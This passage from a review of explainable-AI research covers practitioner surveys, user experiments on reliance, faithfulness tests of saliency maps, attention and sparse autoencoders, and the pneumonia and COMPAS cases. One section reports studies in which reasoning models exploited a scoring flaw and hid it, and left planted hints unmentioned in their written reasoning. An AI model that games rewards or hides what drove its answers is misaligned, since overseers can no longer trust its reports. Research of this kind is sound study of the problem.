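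People who had used explanation methods gave more varied reasons. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 43 people about a recent project, then excluded nine who had used only interpretable-by-design models. The researchers don't describe how they recruited the participants. Of the remaining 34, who could choose several goals, 58.8% had wanted to increase trust, 58.8% to understand patterns in data, 52.9% to debug or improve a model and 8.8% (three people) to comply with regulations. Those who chose understanding patterns wanted to learn about whatever the data described, like the researchers who found boredom to be a risk factor for suicidal thoughts.

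For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), a study specifically of language technology, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues wrote to 94 people whom they knew from earlier research or found through referrals and sites such as LinkedIn. They interviewed 15 of them between December 2023 and September 2024. By their classification, 13 of the 15 wanted explanations at least partly to justify a model's outputs to someone. A data scientist at a consultancy described clients, such as doctors, who were afraid to adopt a model without explanations, and said that an explanation would "remove the blockage". Unfortunately, a plausible explanation would serve that purpose just as well as a faithful one.

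Explanation was a main requirement in the projects of seven interviewees, including some in finance, medicine and recruitment. It was an optional extra for five and played no part for three.

Trust and debugging come up in both studies of users, but legal compliance rarely does. Only one of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees gave it as a motive. This may reflect who answered, because a university researcher running SHAP on a public dataset seldom has to satisfy a regulator. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, heard more about regulation from data scientists in finance. These data scientists' models had to pass an internal audit before deployment, and they hoped explanations would help show that a model was sound.

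### Useful findings or understanding for its own sake

Mosbach and colleagues also asked how much interpretability research had contributed to NLP. On a scale of 1 to 5, most respondents agreed that the progress of the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not that it would have been impossible. They considered interpretability most valuable for work on bias, where 72% called it very important, and for work on reasoning and factual accuracy, where 63% did. For engineering large language models, 31% considered it unimportant.

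Respondents rated the effect of interpretability research on progress lower if they worked on it, read more of it than of other NLP topics, or often used its concepts. Researchers normally have reason to talk up their own field, so these lower ratings deserve some weight. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these respondents may know the work better. They also offer an explanation that is less damaging to the field. Specialists read many ordinary papers while outsiders read only the famous ones, so the two groups may be rating different things.

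Among respondents who didn't work on interpretability, 60% said they took ideas from interpretability research and 65% said it had changed their view of what models can do. Only nine of the 138 said it had no influence on their work.

Forty-two people answered an optional question about what was missing. About a quarter of them wanted a more unified picture instead of findings about individual behaviours. The next most common complaints were that the research was not useful in practice, did not improve models and was not actionable. The few respondents who thought the research unimportant had similar complaints. Some believed that good models need only scale and performance, and that interpretability helps people understand models but not build them.

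Other respondents thought the research should not be judged by its effect on NLP at all. One wrote, "Without it, we're not doing science," and another, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Mosbach and colleagues sympathise and point out that NLP's current focus on performance could change, but they still recommend more actionable work, such as using findings about a model to make it fairer or more efficient.

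*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes actionability as a core criterion for evaluating interpretability research. Researchers would name the problem they eventually want to solve, their audience and the decisions their findings make possible. Where they can, they would also carry out the proposed action and measure its effect. The paper accepts that theoretical work without immediate use remains valuable, but this position would be hard to maintain in peer review. If reviewers score every paper on actionability, a study of how a network represents plural nouns will usually score lower than one that repairs a classifier, even if the guidelines recognize the value of theory.

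### Using methods that people can't check

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 users of explanation methods, who named 16 different techniques between them. Feature attribution was the most popular type of method, used by 24 of the users. Asked why they had picked a particular method, 52.9% mentioned easy implementation or good documentation, 47.1% mentioned its popularity, and only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it.

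Fifteen of the 34 (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users, and 13 had difficulty fitting the method into their existing work. Eight had not checked whether the explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

Yet 26 of the 34 (76.5%) said that the method had helped them at least moderately. The two answers must overlap, because

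$$15 + 26 - 34 = 7,$$

so at least seven people found explanations helpful without knowing how to tell whether they were any good. This isn't necessarily a contradiction. An explanation can give an engineer a lead to check by other means, as when the word "Posting" sent Ribeiro and colleagues back to their newsgroup data. But Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Feeling helped is also different from making better decisions, which only a controlled test can measure.

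Moshkovitz and colleagues think practitioners ignore the available metrics because nobody has shown that those metrics matter to real work. This is a guess, as they did not ask participants why they had not used a metric. Twelve of the 34 participants had used one.

The nine people set aside, who used only readable models, all found those models helpful, and seven found them significantly helpful. Rudin, a co-author of the paper, would expect this result, but nine people are too few to support a comparison.

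Dhaini and colleagues' 15 interviewees sound much less satisfied. All of them used SHAP, LIME or a similar method, and 11 said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. The difference from the 76.5% is probably due largely to the questions asked, since a method can help moderately with one project and still fall short of what its user needs.

Interviewees in industry and academia had similar motives and used similar methods. They differed more in vocabulary, as practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than researchers. Seven of the 15 interviewees treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms.

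Some of the obstacles interviewees described were practical, such as slow calculations, unmaintained software and poorer explanations for languages other than English. Some interviewees could not work out what the EU's AI Act required of them. An engineer without medical training could generate an explanation for a model's reading of a medical text but might not understand it. Large language models were even harder to explain, because methods such as SHAP need so much computation at that size. Dhaini and colleagues suggest using smaller models where they are good enough. Most of the projects discussed involved classification, and the interviews ended in September 2024, so they are weak evidence about how people now explain chatbot output.

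The interviewees wanted explanations to be faithful and simple, but complained that they had no agreed way to evaluate them. One solution they proposed was to build datasets in which people mark the words that justify each answer. Such a dataset would measure plausibility instead of faithfulness, as the human annotations in ERASER do.

This confusion of plausibility with faithfulness also appears in the other studies, where people say they want to know what the model did, but many check whether the explanation agrees with what they already believe. The most common check in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. A company that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed criticized LIME because its explanations did not match human intuition.

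### Who sees the explanations

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so discussed how their organisations had used explanations. Most of this second group came from member organisations of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and research groups together to develop good practice.

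The data scientists without explanation tools mainly hoped for help with debugging and monitoring. One wanted to know whether a model with 60 features would perform equally well with five. In organisations that already used explanations, machine-learning engineers were the most common audience, followed by experts such as loan officers. Of the eight deployed explanations the paper lists, five were for engineers, the other three were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, and none were for the people subject to the model's predictions.

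One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation took too long to run while a customer waited. It also often picked out the same few unusual drivers, who affected everyone's premium even though they were unlike the other customers. Other organisations worried that explanations might reveal private training data, or found that the explanations contradicted their own experts.

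An explanation that reveals the same kind of flaw can be useful to an engineer. One company trained a model to detect raised cheeks in videos of drivers, and heatmaps showed that it relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. An engineer can retrain such a model, but a driver can do very little with the heatmap.

Newer evidence from industry suggests that explanations still mostly stay inside the organisation. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, the LA Times and Der Spiegel. They recruited participants through their own network, LinkedIn and referrals from other interviewees. Seven of the nine organisations personalised the articles they recommended to readers.

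None of the nine explicitly reported using explainability algorithms. One interviewee on a product team thought the engineers "probably use everything", but did not know. Engineers more often picked a few users and checked their recommendations by hand. Three organisations had built dashboards that let editors see what the recommender was doing. Editors can notice problems that an accuracy score does not show. For example, one recommender linked news of arson attacks at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, and the editors objected that the pairing might be inappropriate.

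Interviewees disagreed about showing explanations to readers. Some planned to try labels such as "because you read". Others feared complaints or clutter on the page, and small teams had more urgent work, such as replacing old infrastructure. One engineer doubted that readers cared, recalling that only one person, a student, had got in touch during the recommender's first year. That is poor evidence of what readers want, since people who don't know how a page chose its articles have little reason to write about it. A puzzling article recommendation also does far less harm than a refused loan, so the interviewees' answers may not apply to banks or hospitals.

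Kareem and colleagues conclude that explainability tools mainly support internal debugging, and see this as similar to Bhatt and colleagues' results. The similarity is limited, because the organisations Bhatt and colleagues studied used feature attribution and similar techniques, while the newsrooms in the later study relied on dashboards and manual checks. In both studies, the audience was almost entirely staff.

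Moshkovitz and colleagues found that ten of their 34 survey respondents had intended their explanations for non-experts. This is limited evidence of a change, because the survey covered intended audiences, not who eventually saw the explanations, and most of the projects belonged to academics.

### Whose answers these are

| Study | People | From industry | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
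| Bhatt and colleagues | About 50 | About 40 | Mostly through Partnership on AI members, for those using explanations |
| Mosbach and colleagues | 138 | 28 | Own networks, social media and mailing lists |
| Dhaini and colleagues | 15 | 9 or 10 (the paper gives both) | Invitations to 94 people, plus referrals |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 34 | 6 | Not described |
| Kareem and colleagues | 15 | 15 | Own network, LinkedIn and referrals |

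The largest survey, by Mosbach and colleagues, is the least informative about industrial use, because 27 of its 28 respondents from industry were researchers. PhD students made up 41% of the whole sample, and only five respondents were full professors. Alon Jacovi, who counted the 5,199 XAI papers, is among the respondents who chose to be named in the paper. People who already care about interpretability were probably more likely to spend twelve minutes on a questionnaire about it, so the figure of 133 out of 138 is likely to overstate its standing in NLP.

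Selection affects the complaints differently. Dhaini and colleagues accepted only people with experience of explainable NLP, which would exclude anyone who had looked at the methods and decided against them. Enthusiasm for the subject can't explain why 11 of 15 people with a professional interest in these methods find them insufficient. But people with complaints may have been more likely to take part, since 80 of the 94 people contacted did not take up the invitation and their views are unknown.

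The small samples add further uncertainty. Even if Moshkovitz and colleagues had drawn their 34 respondents at random, the share of all users who find explanations at least moderately helpful could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 88%, and the share who want them for legal compliance anywhere from 3% to 23%. Interviews are better for finding out what kinds of problems exist than how common they are, and Dhaini and colleagues caution against generalising from their percentages.

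All five studies leave out the people whom models are used to judge. The loan officers and customer-support staff in Bhatt and colleagues' examples are intermediaries between the model and the applicant, and the news engineers could only guess what their readers wanted.

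## Controlled tests: do explanations help people and match the model?

Most users Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed felt that an explanation had helped them, but many did not know how to check one. Controlled tests can examine whether explanations help people and whether they match the model. A user experiment gives people explanations and measures whether they make better decisions. A faithfulness test compares the explanation with the model, usually without involving users. It typically changes something in one and checks whether the other changes as it should.

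User experiments are most common in human-computer interaction, the part of XAI research closest to psychology. Researchers in machine learning and NLP rely more on faithfulness tests, partly because probes and circuits often have no users whose decisions they could measure. The division isn't strict, since several of the best-known user experiments used text and one of the best-known faithfulness tests used pictures.

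### Apartment prices and a readable model

Rudin's case for interpretable models rests partly on the hope that people who can read a model will notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested this hope on people estimating the prices of apartments in New York. Most participants were helped by a linear model, which adds a fixed amount for every bathroom, every square foot and so on. Some saw a model with two features and others a model with eight. Within each group, only some participants could see these amounts. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models almost always gave the same price, so that only the presentation differed.

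The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. For each of twelve apartments, the others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last apartment was meant to test whether they would follow a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model's prediction of $1.5 million was far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom.

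People who saw the two-feature model with its amounts guessed its predictions best. But they followed their model no more closely than people with the eight-feature closed box followed theirs, even on ordinary apartments, where following it would have made them more accurate. On the trap apartment, people who could read the model stayed closer to its bad price than people who couldn't, and those with the readable two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

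The harm did not appear in every experiment. In the third, 999 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those with a readable model then did no worse on the unusual apartments. In the fourth the harm returned, but it disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd floor plan. So the harm depends on the procedure, and a simple warning may prevent it. The lack of benefit is more consistent, since a readable model did not help people catch the mistake in any of the four experiments. However, the participants were members of the public who saw only one or two unusual apartments, and a loan officer who has used the same rule for years might do better.

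### Explanations of wrong advice

Many earlier experiments had found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it helped. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. When the AI is that much better, anything that persuades people to agree with it will raise their score, so a test of explanations must also check whether they help people reject bad advice.

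Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as good as a person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the US law school entrance test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants saw its recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words chosen by LIME or phrases chosen by one of the researchers, and for the LSAT questions it was a short written argument. Participants earned money for correct answers, and those judging reviews could also earn a bonus, but not by simply copying the AI.

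People and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not measurably improve their results. On beer reviews, unassisted people scored 82%, people shown the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw LIME's highlights scored 88%. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The AI's mistakes there were mostly on reviews that people found easy, so people may have learned to ignore the AI.

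The team also tried giving the case for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with the doubtful recommendations, as intended, but they still had to find the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. The analysis uses the standardised mean difference,

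$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{average score with explanations} - \text{average score without}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}},$$

which puts different tasks on one scale. Compared with no AI at all, an AI with explanations gave 0.52. Compared with the same kind of AI without explanations, it gave 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that a random person with explanations beats a random person without them about 52.5% of the time.

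Even that may be an overestimate. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the difference was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ reliably. On average, Haag's results largely confirm those of Bansal and colleagues, but results varied between studies, and an average near zero could mean that explanations help in some tasks and harm in others.

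Results in medicine are mixed. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Performance improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two, though this tally counts small and large studies equally. In one of the larger experiments, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 online participants classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. The participants were laypeople, so an explanation could teach them more about the report itself than it would teach a radiologist.

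### Explanations written by language models

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such reasons in a preregistered experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Participants answered hard questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. They saw prepared answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of these answers were wrong, and each came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The table shows how often participants submitted Theta's answer as their own.

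| Theta gave | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| only an answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| an explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, so Bansal and colleagues' main worry applies to chatbots too. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. But the links in the experiment were real and mostly relevant, which users of an actual chatbot can't take for granted, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). This result is less certain, because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

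Later experiments disagree about whether such explanations can also improve decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. People relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, but they were no more accurate. People who saw only the predictions already followed correct ones more often than incorrect ones. Persuasive explanations also slowed decisions.

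*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite on LSAT questions, one of the tasks Bansal and colleagues had used. People who saw a language model's explanations answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its predictions and 55.5% for those who saw explanations by experts. They accepted more of the correct predictions (89.2% against 62.5%) and also recovered from more of the incorrect ones (47.5% against 27.5%). These percentages imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, because

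$$0.6 \times 89.2 + 0.4 \times 47.5 \approx 72.5.$$

People who saw the explanations outperformed the AI, but people who saw only its predictions did worse than it did. The result is important if it holds up, but all the percentages are consistent with only 20 people per condition, each answering ten questions. Perhaps a written argument for a wrong answer to a logic puzzle often contains a flaw that a careful reader can find. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a researcher had deliberately written a reasonable-sounding argument for every wrong option.

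Readers often miss such flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning with deliberately inserted errors. Those who agreed with the model's verdict tended to trust the reasoning and overlook the error.

The strongest positive result comes from explanations that researchers trained to help people decide. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether people could tell if a text was written by a human or an AI. With the text alone, they were right 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing. With five other kinds of explanation, they were right between 51.2% and 55.2% of the time. The researchers then used records of people's decisions to build a simulator of how readers respond to an explanation, and trained the explaining model on its responses. With the resulting explanations, people's accuracy rose to 63.8%.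 It was only 55.2% when the simulator learned from a language model's decisions instead. A language model playing the participant had been right 76.4% of the time with the untrained explanations, so it was a poor substitute for people.

### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

None of these experiments shows whether the explanation accurately described the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a simple check for saliency maps. If a map depends on what the network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map.

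They took a trained network and replaced its parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. After each step they redrew the map and measured how similar it was to the original. In a second check they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "teapot". The network could memorise these labels but not learn what a dog looks like. A map that explains how a network recognises dogs should therefore look different for a network trained this way.

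Maps from plain gradients, the method that Li and colleagues had adapted for text, changed when the parameters did, and so did maps from Grad-CAM. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces especially crisp pictures, hardly changed even after the researchers had scrambled the upper layers. The crisp pictures could mislead because they traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector does without any trained network. A viewer who saw the outline of a bird could easily believe that the network had based its prediction on the bird.

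The check can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't show that a method is good, since a map of pure noise would also change completely when somebody scrambles the network. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues, including members of the Berlin group behind Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, made this objection precise. They showed that uninformative maps easily get high scores. They also showed that large activations in the lower layers tend to keep their influence on the output after the layers above them are scrambled, so some similarity between the maps before and after scrambling is legitimate. Methods like theirs had scored poorly on such checks, which gave them a stake in the matter, but both points are about the test itself and hold regardless.

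### The dispute over attention

Barez and colleagues compare the argument about saliency maps with a later one in NLP about attention. In the recurrent networks of the time, the attention step gave each word $t$ a weight $\alpha_t$, with all the weights adding up to 1. The classifier then based its verdict on the weighted sum

$$\sum_t \alpha_t h_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the network's list of numbers for that word. Many papers coloured the words by their weights and presented the picture as an explanation.

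In a 2019 paper called "Attention is not Explanation", Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested whether these pictures deserved the name. They first compared the weights with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed a word. The two generally agreed only weakly. Then they left the rest of the trained network alone and searched, for one text at a time, for the weights $\tilde\alpha$ that differed most from the original ones while barely affecting the output $\hat y$:

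$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\; \text{difference}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\alpha)| \leq \varepsilon.$$

Jain and Wallace often found very different attention weights that gave almost the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", while the alternative weights emphasised words like "was". They argued that if both sets of weights fit the same output, neither can be called the reason for it.

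This can happen because a recurrent network mixes information between words before the attention step. In "not a good film", the numbers representing "film" may already reflect the "not". If all four words carried the same evidence, any set of attention weights would give the same result.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in the same year with "Attention is not not Explanation". They argued that an explanation does not have to be the only possible one. They also criticized the experiment because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights freely for each text, whereas a real network computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Nobody had shown that a trained network would produce the alternative weights.

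They proposed several tests. In one, they gave every word the same attention weight and retrained the classifier. On some of the datasets, including news articles sorted by topic, it did about as well as with learned attention. Attention made little difference on those datasets, so finding alternative weights there can't show what happens where attention matters. They also trained networks several times from different random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary from that alone. To find alternative weights, they trained a complete second network to reproduce the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible.

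In their last test, they moved the weights into a much simpler network that reads each word without any information from the others. The original weights helped this simple network more than the second network's weights did. The original weights had therefore captured something about which words matter for the task that the second network's weights had not.

I think Wiegreffe and Pinter make the better experimental argument in their reply but concede much of Jain and Wallace's practical point. They showed that Jain and Wallace had not ruled out attention as a faithful explanation of a model's decision, and that the answer depends on the dataset and on what one means by explanation. They did not show that attention is faithful, so researchers who want to use it as an explanation have to test it first, which few had done before 2019. Both papers studied networks with a single attention step,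 so their results don't transfer directly to transformers, which have many in each layer.

### Probes after the random-label controls

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks had a similar effect on probing, where high accuracy alone was no longer enough to claim that a network represents parts of speech. Researchers often used dropout, which switches off random units during training, to stop a probe from memorising, but Hewitt and Liang found that it did little to make the more flexible probes selective.

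Many findings held up under the controls in a weaker form, since simple probes still did far better on real labels than on random ones. But the controls could not show that a model uses the information a probe finds in it. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models on data in which a property such as verb tense was useless for the task, and probes could still recover the property well above chance. Yanai Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing to remove properties from the language model BERT and measured how much worse its word predictions got. The accuracy of an ordinary probe did not predict how much worse they got.

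### AxBench and sparse autoencoders

By 2025 the same demand for baselines had reached sparse autoencoders. Researchers label each component, or feature, that an autoencoder finds by the texts that activate it, for example "mentions of bridges". If the label is right, one should be able to use the feature to detect the concept, and to steer the model towards it by adding the feature's direction $w$ to the activations:

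$$h' = h + a\,w,$$

where $a$ sets the strength.

Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues built a benchmark called AxBench to compare this with simpler methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For steering, another language model graded each response on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero, so a model that only repeated the word "bridge" would fail.

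Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by methods that retrain part of the model. Sparse autoencoders were far behind. They were also poor at detecting concepts. One of the best detection methods, also among the oldest, takes the difference between the average activations for texts with the concept and for texts without it.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the simple methods had learned from labelled examples of each concept and the autoencoders had not. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the best feature, detection improved a great deal. In another reply later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov distinguished features that respond to a concept in the input from features that push the output towards it, and found that few do both strongly. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering became two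 to three times better and competitive with some methods that use labels.

This reply supports using sparse autoencoders for steering more than for explanation. If a feature labelled "bridges" responds to bridges but has little influence on what the model writes about them, only half of what a reader would assume from the label is true. But losing to a prompt is not evidence that a feature is unfaithful, because a prompt can control a model very well without explaining how it works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in 2025. Simpler probes had done better at detecting harmful requests, and the team gave the method lower priority.

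### Written reasoning and planted hints

The explanations most people now see are written by the model itself. Researchers can test these by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified their choices with arguments about the question, almost never mentioning the pattern.

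Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea in 2025 to models trained to reason at length before answering. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a professor believed the answer was A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, they trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

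Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found contradictions without planting anything. They asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model said yes to both and invented a different justification for each. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks nearly perfect on this test but unfaithful on the other, because a model can give consistent answers and still leave out what influenced them.

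The evaluation group METR argued in August 2025 that the hint experiments make written reasoning look less informative than it is. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. When METR made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them step by step, the written reasoning almost always revealed them. Written reasoning may therefore be good evidence about calculations that need written steps but poor evidence about other influences. This distinction is more likely to hold for newer models than the percentages above, which all come from models that have since been replaced.

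Some researchers now test the model's computation instead of its text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied internal states from written reasoning into another run. Its successes are evidence that those states matter, but not that the sentences written at those points describe those states correctly.

### Why the two kinds of result can differ

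Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the actual amounts the model used. No explanation could be more faithful, yet people who saw them were no better at catching the inflated price and sometimes worse. To use an explanation, a person has to notice the relevant part, understand it and know enough about the subject to act on it, and a faithfulness test measures none of these. Moshkovitz and colleagues call faithfulness necessary in most cases but not sufficient, because a correct explanation can still be too coarse to be useful.

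Bansal and colleagues' experiment is the opposite case. One researcher chose the expert highlights by reading the reviews, without looking at how the classifier made its predictions. Participants were about as accurate with these highlights as with LIME's, and tended to rate them as more helpful. An experiment like this can't detect unfaithful explanations, because it doesn't compare them with the model. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, draw on the organisational theorist Karl Weick to suggest why users don't detect them either: people seldom look for a more accurate account once they have a plausible one that lets them get on with their work.

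When explanations are trained on human decisions, the training rewards their effect on the reader. They may point to real signs of AI authorship in the text, which is all a reader needs to classify it. But the reader's accuracy can't show whether those signs determined the model's own judgement. Ehsan and Riedl defend such explanations, arguing that they can be useful without any access to the model. For instance, they suggest that a system could help a user find out whether a chatbot is competent on a subject by breaking a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check.

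This work conflicts less with that of Moshkovitz and colleagues than it seems to, because explanations can serve different purposes. As Kim and colleagues point out, a chatbot's explanation normally gives reasons why the answer is correct, which need not be the reasons why the model produced it. Someone checking a historical date only needs to know whether the date is correct, and sources serve that purpose well. But an applicant who suspects that a bank's model uses race needs to know how the model reached its decision, so an unfaithful explanation is useless to them, however sensible it sounds.

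*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary clinic where staff use a short rule to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised level of troponin (a sign of heart damage) adds 1, age over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. A patient needs 2 points to see the specialist that day. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points and waits, until a high troponin result brings the score to 2.5. A nurse can see exactly what changed the decision. The clinic later adds a chatbot, which recommends sending a patient to the specialist. When a doctor asks what would reverse this advice, the chatbot names a normal troponin result together with a less worrying heart trace. But when the doctor asks what would happen if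 only the troponin result changed, it answers that this depends on the overall picture.

The contrast is persuasive, but it is a thought experiment. The apartment buyers' model was just as easy to check, yet its readers still accepted its prediction for a 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms. A clinic that adopts the rule would need to test whether its nurses notice when the rule is wrong about a patient.

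## Laws, court rulings and deployments: where the demand for explanations came from

The demand for explanations of AI comes from several different pressures. A hospital may fear faults in a model it has not yet used, a defendant may object to a secret score, a bank may have a legal duty to its applicants, and an AI company may worry about its own product. Papers on explanation often merge these pressures by opening with the claim that AI now makes decisions everywhere, so people need to know the reasons for them. Calderon and Reichart, for example, write that a surge in the use of language models led to an "explosion" of research on interpreting them. Some of the pressures are decades older than that research boom, and most don't require anyone to look inside a model.

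### The asthma rule

Lipton's example of a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk comes from a study in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the neural networks gave the patient who died a higher risk score in 86% of pairs on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

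The rule that asthma lowers risk came from a model in the study that learned readable rules. The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned it from the same data, though people often retell the story as if somebody had caught the neural network making the mistake. Logistic regression had learned the rule too, but there the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

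They knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment and survived more often, and the network would then have recommended sending them home. So the hospitals never used it, and the planned clinical trial went ahead only with models that people could read.

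Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on 14,199 of the patients. It has the form

$$g(\text{risk}) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $g$ puts the risk on a suitable scale, each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and the last sum covers ten selected pairs of features. A doctor can look at each curve and redraw it. The model was about as accurate as the old neural network. It again gave asthma patients a lower risk, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too had received earlier or more intensive care. In a 2017 conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana concludes that the network of the 1990s had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody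 noticed at the time because the rule-based model happened to have no rules about them.

The caution of the 1990s therefore looks justified, although nobody ever examined the network to confirm what it had learned. People usually demand explanations after AI has spread, but in this case the researchers wanted to check a model before anyone used it, and it was not used because they couldn't.

### COMPAS: a secret formula

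COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool that Rudin compared with three readable rules, became the subject of a public dispute in May 2016. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Among those who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. The data also support this claim, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants rated medium or high risk were arrested again.

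Both sides could be right because of an identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published later that year. For any group,

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1 - \text{miss rate}),$$

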